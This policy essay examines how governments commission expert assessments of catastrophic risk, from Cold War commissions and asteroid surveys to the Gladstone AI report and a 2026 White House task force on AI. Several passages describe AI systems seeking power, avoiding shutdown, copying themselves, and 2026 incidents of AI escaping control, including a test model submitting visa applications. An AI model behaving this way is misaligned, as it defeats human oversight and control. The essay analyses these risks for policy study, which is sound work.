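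Schmidt's defenders can fairly say that few people knew as much about building AI, and that the commissioners' employers were public. Congress had also told the commission to study American competitiveness, so the emphasis on China did not originate with Schmidt, and many people with no investments shared it. Nobody has shown that Schmidt's holdings changed a recommendation. But the advice would have helped AI companies generally, and readers in 2021 didn't know about the investments, so they could not take them into account. The ethics rules may not have helped much, since a call for more research spending is probably too broad to count as a particular matter.

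The commission also worked in private until a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, forced it to open its records and meetings. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The government argued that the commission could not also be an advisory committee, but in June 2020 McFadden ruled that it was both and had to hold open meetings. By then it had been meeting for more than a year. Neither ruling dealt with the members' investments or with balance.

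### What exclusion would cost

Barring everyone with a stake would remove knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. The IAP, a network of national academies, observes in its policy that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest but also give them needed insight. On one biotechnology panel, the US Academies made an exception for two of the 13 members, whose industry ties broke the usual rule, according to a press report reposted in GMWatch's *US National Academy of Sciences biotech panel faces conflict of interest questions*.

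The shortage of independent experts is worse in AI, because a handful of companies train the most capable models and few professors have the computing power to study them at that scale. JASON's 2017 report was weaker because the group heard mainly from academics. People who have recently left a developer are a partial alternative, though some still own shares in the company.

This argument supports consulting experts who have a stake, but it doesn't show that they should write the conclusions. A panel needs a developer's engineers to explain how the company monitors its agents, but has much less need for their help in deciding how much risk the public should accept.

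### Do the remedies work?

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the most common remedy and may be the weakest. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was kept secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who were told about the incentive discounted the advice, but by too little, and their estimates were higher than those of people who were not told. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate. An expert committee is very different from this experiment, and its members can challenge one another, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

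Using experts with a stake as witnesses instead of authors deals with the problem more directly. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, lets experts with conflicts attend as "invited specialists". They can share what they know, but they do not draft the evaluation or vote on it. Good tests of whether this produces more accurate conclusions are hard to find. Witnesses can still choose what to reveal, so a panel also needs documents and witnesses from the other side.

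Another approach is to pair opponents and make them work through their disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks. Over that time, the typical worried participant's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the typical sceptic's rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The exercise also identified evidence that would matter to both sides, such as whether independent testers find before 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A commissioner could use a list of such evidence to decide what to measure. Team B had opponents too, but its organizers put strong advocates on only one side and did not make the two sides work through their differences.

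Independent review has a better record. Reviewers found serious errors in the reactor safety study and in both risk assessments for the Kansas laboratory. But they worked from finished texts, and the reactor review came nearly three years after the study was published. Reviewers also can't easily repair a study designed around the wrong question.

Dissent is easy to publish, and Cold War intelligence estimates provide an unusually long record of it. In 1960 Air Force intelligence dissented five times from an estimate, arguing that the Soviet Union was seeking clear superiority and might soon force the United States to choose between war and retreat. The Cuban missile crisis two years later arose from Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union backed down. In 1966 the Air Force dissented again, saying that the Soviets wanted at least as many missiles and bombers as the Americans, and this time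 it was right. Readers can therefore learn from a dissenting footnote that the experts disagree, which a single agreed text can hide, but they cannot tell from it whom to believe.

Structured elicitation is a way to test how far each expert's judgment can be trusted. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, analysts first ask each expert questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a range that should have a 90 percent chance of containing the true answer. On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. Analysts then give more weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow, regardless of seniority or employer, and use those weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions. Experts whose interests distort their test answers lose weight, but the test does not detect bias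 that affects only an expert's answers to the real questions.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked this method on 33 studies by setting aside some of the test questions. The weighted answers scored higher than a simple average on a combined measure of reliability and precision in 26 of the studies. They were more precise but somewhat less reliable. Cooke had an obvious interest in the result.

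The method is harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because skill at questions with known answers may not carry over to events without precedent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists said about 9 percent and the superforecasters about 2 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups were too sceptical, but the specialists, who probably had more at stake in AI, were closer.

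## What separates influential assessments from ignored ones?

Well-chosen experts make an assessment more reliable, but officials can still ignore it. In January 2001 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that terrorists were likely to attack Americans on their own soil within 25 years, and proposed a single agency for homeland security. Newspapers barely covered the report, and the new president and vice president declined a briefing. In August 2001 the report would have looked like a failure. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, as the political scientist Jordan Tama recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011).

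### Why influence is hard to measure

The usual measure of influence is the share of recommendations that a government adopts, which depends heavily on who counts and when. FDD, the think tank that houses the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's successor, reported in *Recipe for Success* (2025), its guide for future commissions, that three-quarters of the commission's recommendations had been implemented. Thirteen days later, it published Ma and Montgomery's count, which was 35 percent, or about 70 percent including recommendations "nearing implementation".

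A count also includes weakened reforms among the successes. The 9/11 Commission proposed a director of national intelligence, and Congress created the post in 2004 but withheld much of the authority over budgets and staff that the commission wanted. Its work also led to a board to protect privacy and civil liberties. A scholar in Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of Tama's book on commissions, called the board "virtually invisible" under two presidents.

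A study may also get credit for something that would have happened anyway. The idea of an intelligence director goes back at least to 1971, and Lee Hamilton, the 9/11 Commission's vice chair, had endorsed it before the commission started work. Tama accepts that most commission proposals are old, but argues that commissions contribute mainly by giving them the approval of both parties. The timing supports his argument in the case of the intelligence director. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed creating the post, and Congress approved it within months of the commission's report, which came nearly three years after the attacks. The evidence that Hart and Rudman's commission made a difference is weaker. A congressional aide told Tama that the Department of Homeland Security would not exist without it, but that is one person's opinion,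 and some reorganization was likely after 11 September anyway.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. The secrecy specialist Steven Aftergood said in KPBS's *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010) that the 9/11 Commission was unusual because the government adopted many of its proposals. He had shelves of reports on secrecy, going back 50 years, that "produced no policy consequences whatsoever." Historians and journalists rarely write about such reports. FDD's evidence has a similar bias because it asked the Solarium commission's own members and staff why they had succeeded. They mentioned draft bills, frequent meetings and more than 80 speaking events, but the staff of a forgotten commission might list much the same things.

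### Tama's 51 commissions

The best remedy for this bias is to study every commission of a given kind, including the obscure ones. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011) covers all 51 US commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. To qualify, a panel had to be temporary and purely advisory, include at least one private citizen, and have no more than four years to report.

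Tama measured influence in two ways. One was whether the government adopted a commission's main proposals, at least in part, within two years. The other was a rating from one (no impact) to five (very large impact), drawn from interviews with 209 commissioners, staff members and officials. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. The median was 2.95.

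Tama expected commissions to have more influence if they followed a crisis, were created by the executive branch or had a narrow mandate. Holsti and colleagues report that the results largely supported all three expectations. According to FDD, the government carried out, on average, about half the recommendations of commissions that the executive branch created in response to a crisis, compared with about 31 percent for commissions that did not follow a crisis. Political credibility mattered more than specialized knowledge.

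Tama argues that after a disaster or scandal, politicians feel pressure to act but often disagree on what to do. A report signed by respected members of both parties gives them something to agree on. Presidents can act faster than Congress to set up a panel while the pressure lasts. Narrow proposals also help because they threaten fewer interests.

Another possible explanation for the effect of a crisis is that disasters lead to reform with or without a commission. The effect of executive appointment is open to similar doubt, since a president may appoint a panel to support a plan, and the panel then looks influential because its sponsor already wanted what it proposed. President Reagan wanted the Scowcroft Commission to give "blue-ribbon sanction" to a new land-based missile, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Commission the Truth*. But presidents cannot fully control their panels. In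 1968 President Johnson's commission on urban riots embarrassed him by implying that his social programmes weren't working, and its report produced no significant change in policy.

The ratings are also limited by the number of interviews, which ranged from two to twenty per commission, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, pointed out that a terrorism commission under Paul Bremer scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main proposals in the following year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson credited it with many quiet improvements inside the agencies. Johnson was not a neutral judge, since he had worked for that commission's chairman, but a handful of interviews is still too few to rank commissions reliably. Tama replied that the officials who gave ratings would have known about quiet changes that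 a count of laws could not detect.

Tama's statistical chapter did not include unanimity among its hypotheses, so the evidence that unanimity makes a report more influential seems to come mostly from individual cases. Only 11 of the 18 members of President Obama's commission on the federal debt approved its plan, and Congress did not enact it. Harsh dissents marred a congressional inquiry into the 11 September attacks, and the unanimous 9/11 Commission soon overshadowed it. But more than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied were unanimous, including many with little influence. Members may also reach agreement by leaving out whatever divides them. One Solarium commissioner told FDD that the group had weighed whether each divisive issue was worth the risk of a minority view that critics could exploit. A unanimous report may therefore succeed partly because its recommendations are easier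 to adopt.

Two prominent commissions don't fit the pattern. Congress created the 9/11 Commission with a broad mandate, yet it scored higher than any other. Congress also created the Solarium commission with a broad mandate, and no particular crisis prompted it. FDD presents it as an exception because the government had at least partly implemented 58 percent of its recommendations within two years. But FDD describes the 31 percent average as recommendations "fully adopted", and the Solarium commission's own figure for full implementation at that point was 30.5 percent, almost exactly average. If Tama counted partial adoption, as Johnson's review indicates, the commission did do unusually well, though the comparison is loose because Tama counted only main proposals and the Solarium commission counted all 82.

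### Zegart on why presidents appoint commissions

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, studied every presidential commission over a 20-year period and was much less impressed. Commissions are "almost worthless in terms of policy impact", Zegart told KPBS, but have "tremendous political value". They let a president respond to a problem without giving it much time, and presidents tend to use them when existing agencies cannot solve the problem.

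Zegart examined twelve major commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks. Most recommended essentially the same reorganization of the agencies, and the government did little about it. Tama attributes the difference between their findings partly to standards, because Zegart asked whether agencies had carried out a reform and Tama asked only whether the government had adopted it. The periods also differed, and most of Zegart's twelve reported without a major crisis to help them. By Tama's own results, such commissions should have little effect. Studies of emerging catastrophic risks usually start in similar conditions, so their sponsors should probably expect results closer to Zegart's.

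A commission can lead to reform even if it was appointed partly for political reasons. In 2004 Bush created a commission on the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons, in part to "get out in front" of an issue that threatened his re-election, according to a newspaper report that Tama quotes in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*. The commission still helped bring about major intelligence reforms.

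Newer statistical work is scarce. Tama later extended the data to January 2009 for *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, which again found that commissions often help bring about reform after a crisis. The article adds that presidents can use commissions to assert power over agencies, since many commission proposals centralize policy. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, a study of British inquiries, found that politicians' wish to avoid blame and the amount of media attention strongly influence whether they appoint an inquiry. This finding is consistent with Zegart's account of motives, but the study does not measure what the inquiries changed.

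### The asteroid survey

The search for large asteroids is one of the few cases in which assessments of catastrophic risk led to a measurable result. After an asteroid passed close to Earth in 1989, a society of aerospace engineers urged Congress to act, and in 1990 Congress told NASA to study how to find such objects. A House committee reasoned that the chance of a large impact was extremely small, but the consequences would be so great that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat.

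The resulting workshop report, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, edited by the astronomer David Morrison (1992), proposed an international network of telescopes with the same name. According to the report, a nearly complete census of large asteroids would take about 25 years with the network, compared with several centuries at the existing rate of discovery. Morrison (2002) recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that the idea had very little support outside the House committee at first.

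In 1994, the year astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, the committee asked NASA for a plan to find the threatening objects larger than one kilometre within ten years. If one of these hit Earth, it could ruin harvests worldwide. NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* estimated that there were about 2,000 of them and that astronomers had found 7 percent. In 1998 Congress set the target at 90 percent by 2008, and NASA had its Jet Propulsion Laboratory set up an office to help reach it, according to *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018).

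NASA met the target after the deadline. In 2009 the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* described the agency as "close". According to NASA JPL's *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth*, data from a space telescope in 2011 put the total at 981, and astronomers had found 911 of them, or 93 percent. None of the known objects threatens Earth in the next few centuries.

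The lower estimate of the total made the target easier to reach. If there had been 2,000 large asteroids, the 911 known ones would have been only 46 percent of them. The number of known objects, which rose from about 140 to 911, is a better measure of progress.

Astronomers would have made some of those discoveries without the study. The University of Arizona had been developing an asteroid search since 1981, and more than half of all discoveries from 1998 to 2004 came from a programme that used technology the Air Force had developed to track satellites. The forecast that the search would otherwise take "several centuries" was therefore too pessimistic. Still, NASA helped pay for that programme and several others, so the target probably speeded up the search considerably.

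The survey was also cheap. NASA was spending about $1 million a year on it in 1997, and a House committee provided $1.6 million for fiscal year 1999. Later budgets dropped this funding, but the sums were small enough for NASA to take from other programmes.

In 2005 Congress set a second target, to find 90 percent of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The commissioner, the agency and the form of the target were the same, but these objects are fainter and much more numerous, and the search needed new telescopes. Neither Congress nor the administration provided new money in the first years. In February 2026 a NASA official said the agency had found about 40 percent of roughly 25,000 such objects, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. NASA now plans to launch a space telescope for this search by 2028, at an estimated cost of $1.6 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation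 and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). That is 1,000 times what the House committee provided for the whole search in 1999.

### The cases compared

The table rates the asteroid study and the main cases from earlier sections on seven features. "Decision pending" means that officials faced a particular choice when they received the study, and "specific proposal" means that the study recommended a definite action.

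| Study | Recipient could act | Decision pending | Crisis | Members agreed | Specific proposal | Published | Follow-up body | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON on a sensor barrier, 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Yes | No | Yes | The military built it; its value is disputed |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Congress extended the accident insurance law, perhaps for other reasons |
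| Lewis review of that study, 1978 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The regulator withdrew its endorsement within months |
| Charney on climate, 1979 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Officials understood warming differently; no law |
| OTA on missile defence, 1988 | Yes | Yes | No | Not required | No | Partly | No | Sceptics gained a technical case |
| *Computers at Risk*, 1991 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody set up the proposed foundation |
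| Asteroid workshop, 1992 | Yes | No | Partly | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Yes | Congress set a target, and NASA met it late |
| Marsh commission, 1997 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | A presidential directive, slow to take effect |
| Fink report, 2004 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An advisory board soon; federal review of experiments years later |
| Commission on weapons of mass destruction, 2008 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The forecast drew more attention than the advice |
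| Review of the Kansas laboratory, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Congress ordered a new assessment; the design improved |
| Gain-of-function review, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes | A new review process, since replaced |
| Solarium commission, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many proposals became law; some later weakened |
| RAND on global catastrophic risk, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Little public sign of action |

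In five of these cases, a recipient with the power to act faced a pending decision and received an at least partly specific proposal. Each time, the government took traceable action. The reactor study and the missile defence report reached powerful recipients at the right time but contained no definite proposal, and their effects are much harder to identify. This pattern is only suggestive, because anyone rating these cases already knows how they ended.

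Publication and agreement explain little of the difference in influence, since nearly all the studies had both. A secret study can also lead directly to action, as the one on the sensor barrier did.

### Quality, timing, politics and cost

There is little evidence that good analysis makes a study influential, though it does make any influence the study has more likely to be beneficial. Officials responded differently to Hart and Rudman's January 2001 report after the September 11 attacks, although its quality had not changed. Officials also adopted the sensor barrier, whose value is still disputed.

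The evidence for timing is much stronger. Tama's statistics, Zegart's twelve commissions and the Hart-Rudman case all suggest that a crisis makes reform easier. A crisis isn't essential, since a deadline can also force officials to decide. Congress had to pass a defence bill in 2020, and the Solarium commission had draft text ready. Its executive director told FDD that the pandemic also helped, by disrupting lobbying for other provisions that would normally compete for space in the bill.

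There is also good evidence that an assessment needs a powerful recipient to be influential. Tama said that a commission needs a champion inside the government, but that the champion may appear only after the report. For example, Lieberman became keenly interested in a homeland security department only after the September 11 attacks.

Politics can defeat a study even when it has such a champion. The president wanted a deal from the debt commission, and 12 of its members were sitting legislators, but those legislators faced the usual pressure from their parties. Tama therefore prefers respected members who have left office, whereas FDD advises appointing legislators who lead the relevant committees. Both may be right, because sitting legislators probably help when the parties have not yet taken sides. The parties had fixed positions on taxes and spending but few on cybersecurity.

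The evidence that specific proposals and follow-up make assessments more influential is plausible but weaker. *Computers at Risk* made a definite proposal that nobody took up, and Tama found no clear evidence that commissions do better with fewer recommendations. Highlighting a few still seems wise, since journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful. The 9/11 commissioners campaigned for their proposals with private money after their commission closed, while Harold Brown of the less influential Aspin-Brown Commission admitted, "We didn't make a big push." But donors and volunteers are more likely to support a commission that is already popular, and the commission on weapons of mass destruction also followed up, with less clear results.

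The cost of the remedy probably gets too little attention. It is the clearest difference between the two asteroid targets, although the second was also technically harder. Public support did not make up for the expense. The Space Review cites a poll in which more people called watching for dangerous asteroids a top NASA priority than any other mission listed, while only 12 percent said the same of sending people to the Moon.

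Recommendations can also be hard to adopt because they would take power away from people, as with the Solarium commission's unsuccessful proposal for a single cybersecurity committee in each chamber of Congress. A severe enough crisis can overcome objections to both expense and loss of power. After the September 11 attacks, the Department of Homeland Security took over 22 organizations and about 180,000 employees, which would have been very hard to arrange before the attacks.

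## What has the US government commissioned on AI loss of control?

The US government appears to have asked outsiders about AI loss of control only a few times. RAND's 2024 study for the Department of Homeland Security covered it briefly, under one of six hazards. The State Department had already paid a small firm, Gladstone AI, for a study with loss of control as one of its two main subjects. In October 2026 a White House task force agreed to commission a report from PCAST, the president's science advisory council, on several AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

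### How the State Department came to hire Gladstone

In 2021, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had founded an AI company, began briefing US officials on the dangers of AI. The brothers told Time, in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, that many officials agreed the risks were serious but said some other team was responsible for them. Late that year they found a receptive audience in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who then ran Gladstone, gave further briefings. Then, in October 2022, the bureau invited proposals for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

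In 2022, a State Department bureau asked for a comprehensive assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI in a notice titled *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security*. It specifically mentioned misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The bureau offered a single award of up to $250,000, less than a quarter of what the National Institutes of Health paid for the gain-of-function assessment, and gave applicants about a month to apply. Gladstone, which had four people, won the award.

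The competition was open, but Gladstone had helped persuade the bureau that the problem existed, so officials already had a good idea of Gladstone's views. This may be hard to avoid with a new danger, because few people have studied it. The notice describes the award as a cooperative agreement, a form of federal assistance similar to a grant, although Time and Gladstone call it a contract. Procurement rules on contractors' conflicts of interest don't cover cooperative agreements.

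Work on the report probably began in late January 2023, since the authors say they worked for thirteen months and the report is dated 26 February 2024. VentureBeat reports that work began in October 2022, but the bureau accepted proposals until 28 November, so October was probably the date of the tender.

The authors spoke to more than 200 people, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud computing companies, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris told GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that they sought out sceptics as well as worried researchers, and talked to developers' executives, policy staff and engineers. They also held workshops where weapons experts from across the government looked for faults in the analysis and recommendations.

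### What the authors concluded

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) divides the danger from AI into weaponization and loss of control. It defines loss of control as a failure in which a future system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This definition covers only the most extreme cases, and would exclude an agent that copied itself to outside computers and evaded its developer for a week.

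The report argues that a very capable system will find effective ways to pursue whatever goal it has. For most goals, those ways include acquiring power and avoiding being switched off, since a system that is off cannot finish its task. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that such a system's goals match their own. The report concludes that systems built with current techniques might be uncontrollable and "could behave adversarially to human beings by default".

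*Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) noted that Harris and colleagues acknowledged having "no direct empirical evidence" that a future system with general human-level abilities would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. They relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, which they said had significant limitations. RAND's researchers had similarly little evidence that year and emphasized the lack of compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years. Harris and colleagues argued instead that a severe, uncertain and irreversible danger called for a wide margin of safety. The two teams disagreed mainly about how a government should act when it lacks evidence.

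The report's most widely quoted numbers are among its weakest. The authors asked technical staff at leading developers for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and the answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the authors called these estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias. After publication, Edouard Harris said they had asked only five to ten people and that the 20 percent figure was something of an outlier.

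Nothing happened that year that most people would describe in those terms, but a single year is weak evidence about whether estimates this low were accurate. The question is also hard to score as worded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report at length, pointed out that an election result could count as global and irreversible.

### What they proposed

The plan has five parts, which the authors call lines of effort:

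- Within one to three years, the president would set up an observatory to monitor AI, a task force to oversee interim safety rules for developers, and tighter controls on the supply of chips.
- Agencies would train staff, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and prepare contingency plans.
- The government would pay for research on AI safety and develop standards.
- Congress would create a regulator with the power to license AI development, and make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law.
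- The United States would seek a treaty and an international agency to verify compliance.

The most controversial proposal was to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Regulators would choose the limit by starting from a "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. In the example given, matching GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would take at least 18 months even on worst-case assumptions. Another proposal was for the government to consider banning the release of powerful models' weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, possibly with prison sentences for violators.

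Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, found the structure sensible but the limits far too strict. The forbidden tier in the example began at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and one estimate put GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10^25, so the rule would have required developers to use less computation than GPT-4 had. Mowshowitz thought the lowest realistic limit was 10^27, which is 100 times higher. Gladstone replied that the figures only illustrated how to calculate a limit and were not recommendations. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat them as proposals anyway, which seems right. Readers similarly remembered the reactor safety study's meteorite comparison without its footnote.

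### Reception and influence

The authors state on the first page that their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. A State Department official repeated this to CNN while confirming that the department had commissioned the work. Like RAND's disclaimer, this one let the authors write things that no official would have cleared, but it also left no one in government to defend their proposals.

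Supporters mostly welcomed the call to act. Control AI, a campaign group, found it "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels", and Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a non-profit called Fairly Trained, called the report "extremely important". David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" in it but also real threats, and thought its advice on protecting the AI supply chain was good. He doubted that human-level AI was close, an objection that was stronger in March 2024 than it is now, given how far general-purpose models have advanced.

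Critics of the report's evidence had a stronger case. Mowshowitz agreed with most of its conclusions but thought it would not persuade an informed sceptic. Its account of poor safety practices at the developers relied on a few alarming quotations, which a sceptical reader could assume came from the three most worried people among 200. The report could have included the share of interviewees who thought their employer was unprepared, which would have been much harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz also noted that it covered loss of control only through misaligned goals, and left out the possibility that competition would lead people to hand over control willingly.

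Other critics questioned the authors' independence. Beall left Gladstone to found a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, to campaign for AI safety laws. It launched the day the report came out. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris said that the committee was entirely separate from the firm, that Gladstone had taken no outside funding, and that the department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". But the firm did have a commercial interest, because it sold AI briefings to government employees and the plan recommended heavy spending on educating officials about AI.

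The report's direct influence is hard to find. The government has not banned large training runs, and Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told Time that it was "extremely unlikely" to do so without some outside shock. Congress has not created the licensing agency either. The study was meant to help the bureau decide whether to monitor AI, but the State Department did not tell Time whether the bureau had decided to do so.

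Later grants from the same office are the best candidates for a traceable effect of Gladstone's report. In spring 2024, the State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* offered $2 million to help AI developers guard against theft. Theft was one of Gladstone's main concerns, and the notice appeared within weeks of the report, but officials may have planned it earlier and did not cite Gladstone in explaining its background. Later in 2024, the department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* offered $4 million for work on AI models of molecules, and the office was inviting proposals under the same title in 2026. These grants deal with people stealing or misusing AI, which fits the office's work on weapons much better than loss of control does.

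The authors may have had more influence on how officials think. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and the other towards superintelligence, and that the second got less attention. But many others were making similar arguments by then.

### The Super Intelligence Force turns to PCAST

Allen's outside shock may have come in 2026. That September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and AI executives signed an accord he called "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord let the companies define their own oversight.

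On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Three other officials help to lead it, including Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it must rely on the powers of its members' agencies and of the president.

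The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also agreed to commission the PCAST report. The report is to evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use applications" (with both peaceful and harmful uses); and model control and accountability. The 120-day deadline applies to the task force, but PCAST would presumably have to finish earlier for its findings to be useful.

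That schedule is tight. The gain-of-function assessment covered only one kind of biological research and still took about six months from work plan to report. PCAST will probably have to summarize existing evidence, with little time for new analysis.

The phrase "model control and accountability" is also vague. It could refer to whether developers can keep a system from acting on its own, who is allowed to possess a powerful model, or who should pay when one causes harm. The task force's early work suggests that it cares at least partly about the first. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents.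 But a panel could write a whole chapter on legal responsibility without assessing how likely a loss of control is.

A task force and an early-warning system both resemble proposals Gladstone made two and a half years earlier. That gap and the incidents of 2026 make a direct link doubtful.

### Who sits on the council

Trump appointed 13 people to PCAST in March 2026. All but one are technology executives, and at least nine are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. The appointees include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and the investor Marc Andreessen. The only academic researcher is John Martinis, a quantum physicist who shared a 2025 Nobel Prize. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios,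 the White House science director.

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* describes the members as the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology". Kratsios said the council would help ensure that the United States continued to lead. A reasonable argument for appointing such people is that they know how companies build and sell AI and can get an answer from their own engineers in a day. Three of the executives have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, observed that presidents have usually chosen members who reflect their priorities.

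But the White House made these appointments almost seven months before the task force asked about AI risk. The White House said at the time that the council would focus on what new technologies meant for American workers. It did not choose the members to judge whether AI systems could escape control.

Critics objected to the lack of scientists on the council. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that it had no biologist. That absence matters more now that biosecurity is a third of the council's assignment. President Biden's council had 19 academic researchers among its 28 members, and Trump's first-term council had seven among 13. None of the 13 current appointees is known mainly for research on AI safety.

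The members' stakes are at least as much of a problem. Seven of the 13 come from companies that develop AI models or sell the chips, servers or computing services that run them. If all seven stepped aside from the work on model control, the remaining members would be three technology investors, two heads of nuclear-energy companies and Martinis. Some members also have firm public positions. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that Andreessen reacted "with defiance" even to mild, non-binding statements about making AI safe.

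Staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research and development center, largely prepare the reports of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), so the people who draft this one may have no stake in AI companies. The council's members still decide what it says. PCAST can have up to 24 members, and the White House said in March that it would soon appoint more. A few biologists and AI safety researchers would improve the council's balance, but only if they joined early enough to shape the report. By early November, the White House was citing the commissioned report as part of its response to AI risk, without describing any findings.

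### CAISSI, the government's own tester

PCAST could get independent evidence from CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the centre, so it may have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

The centre is poorly equipped to help. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its results. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

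Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since senior officials can easily ignore an agency that few of them have heard of, and JASON survived in 2019 because another agency wanted its work.

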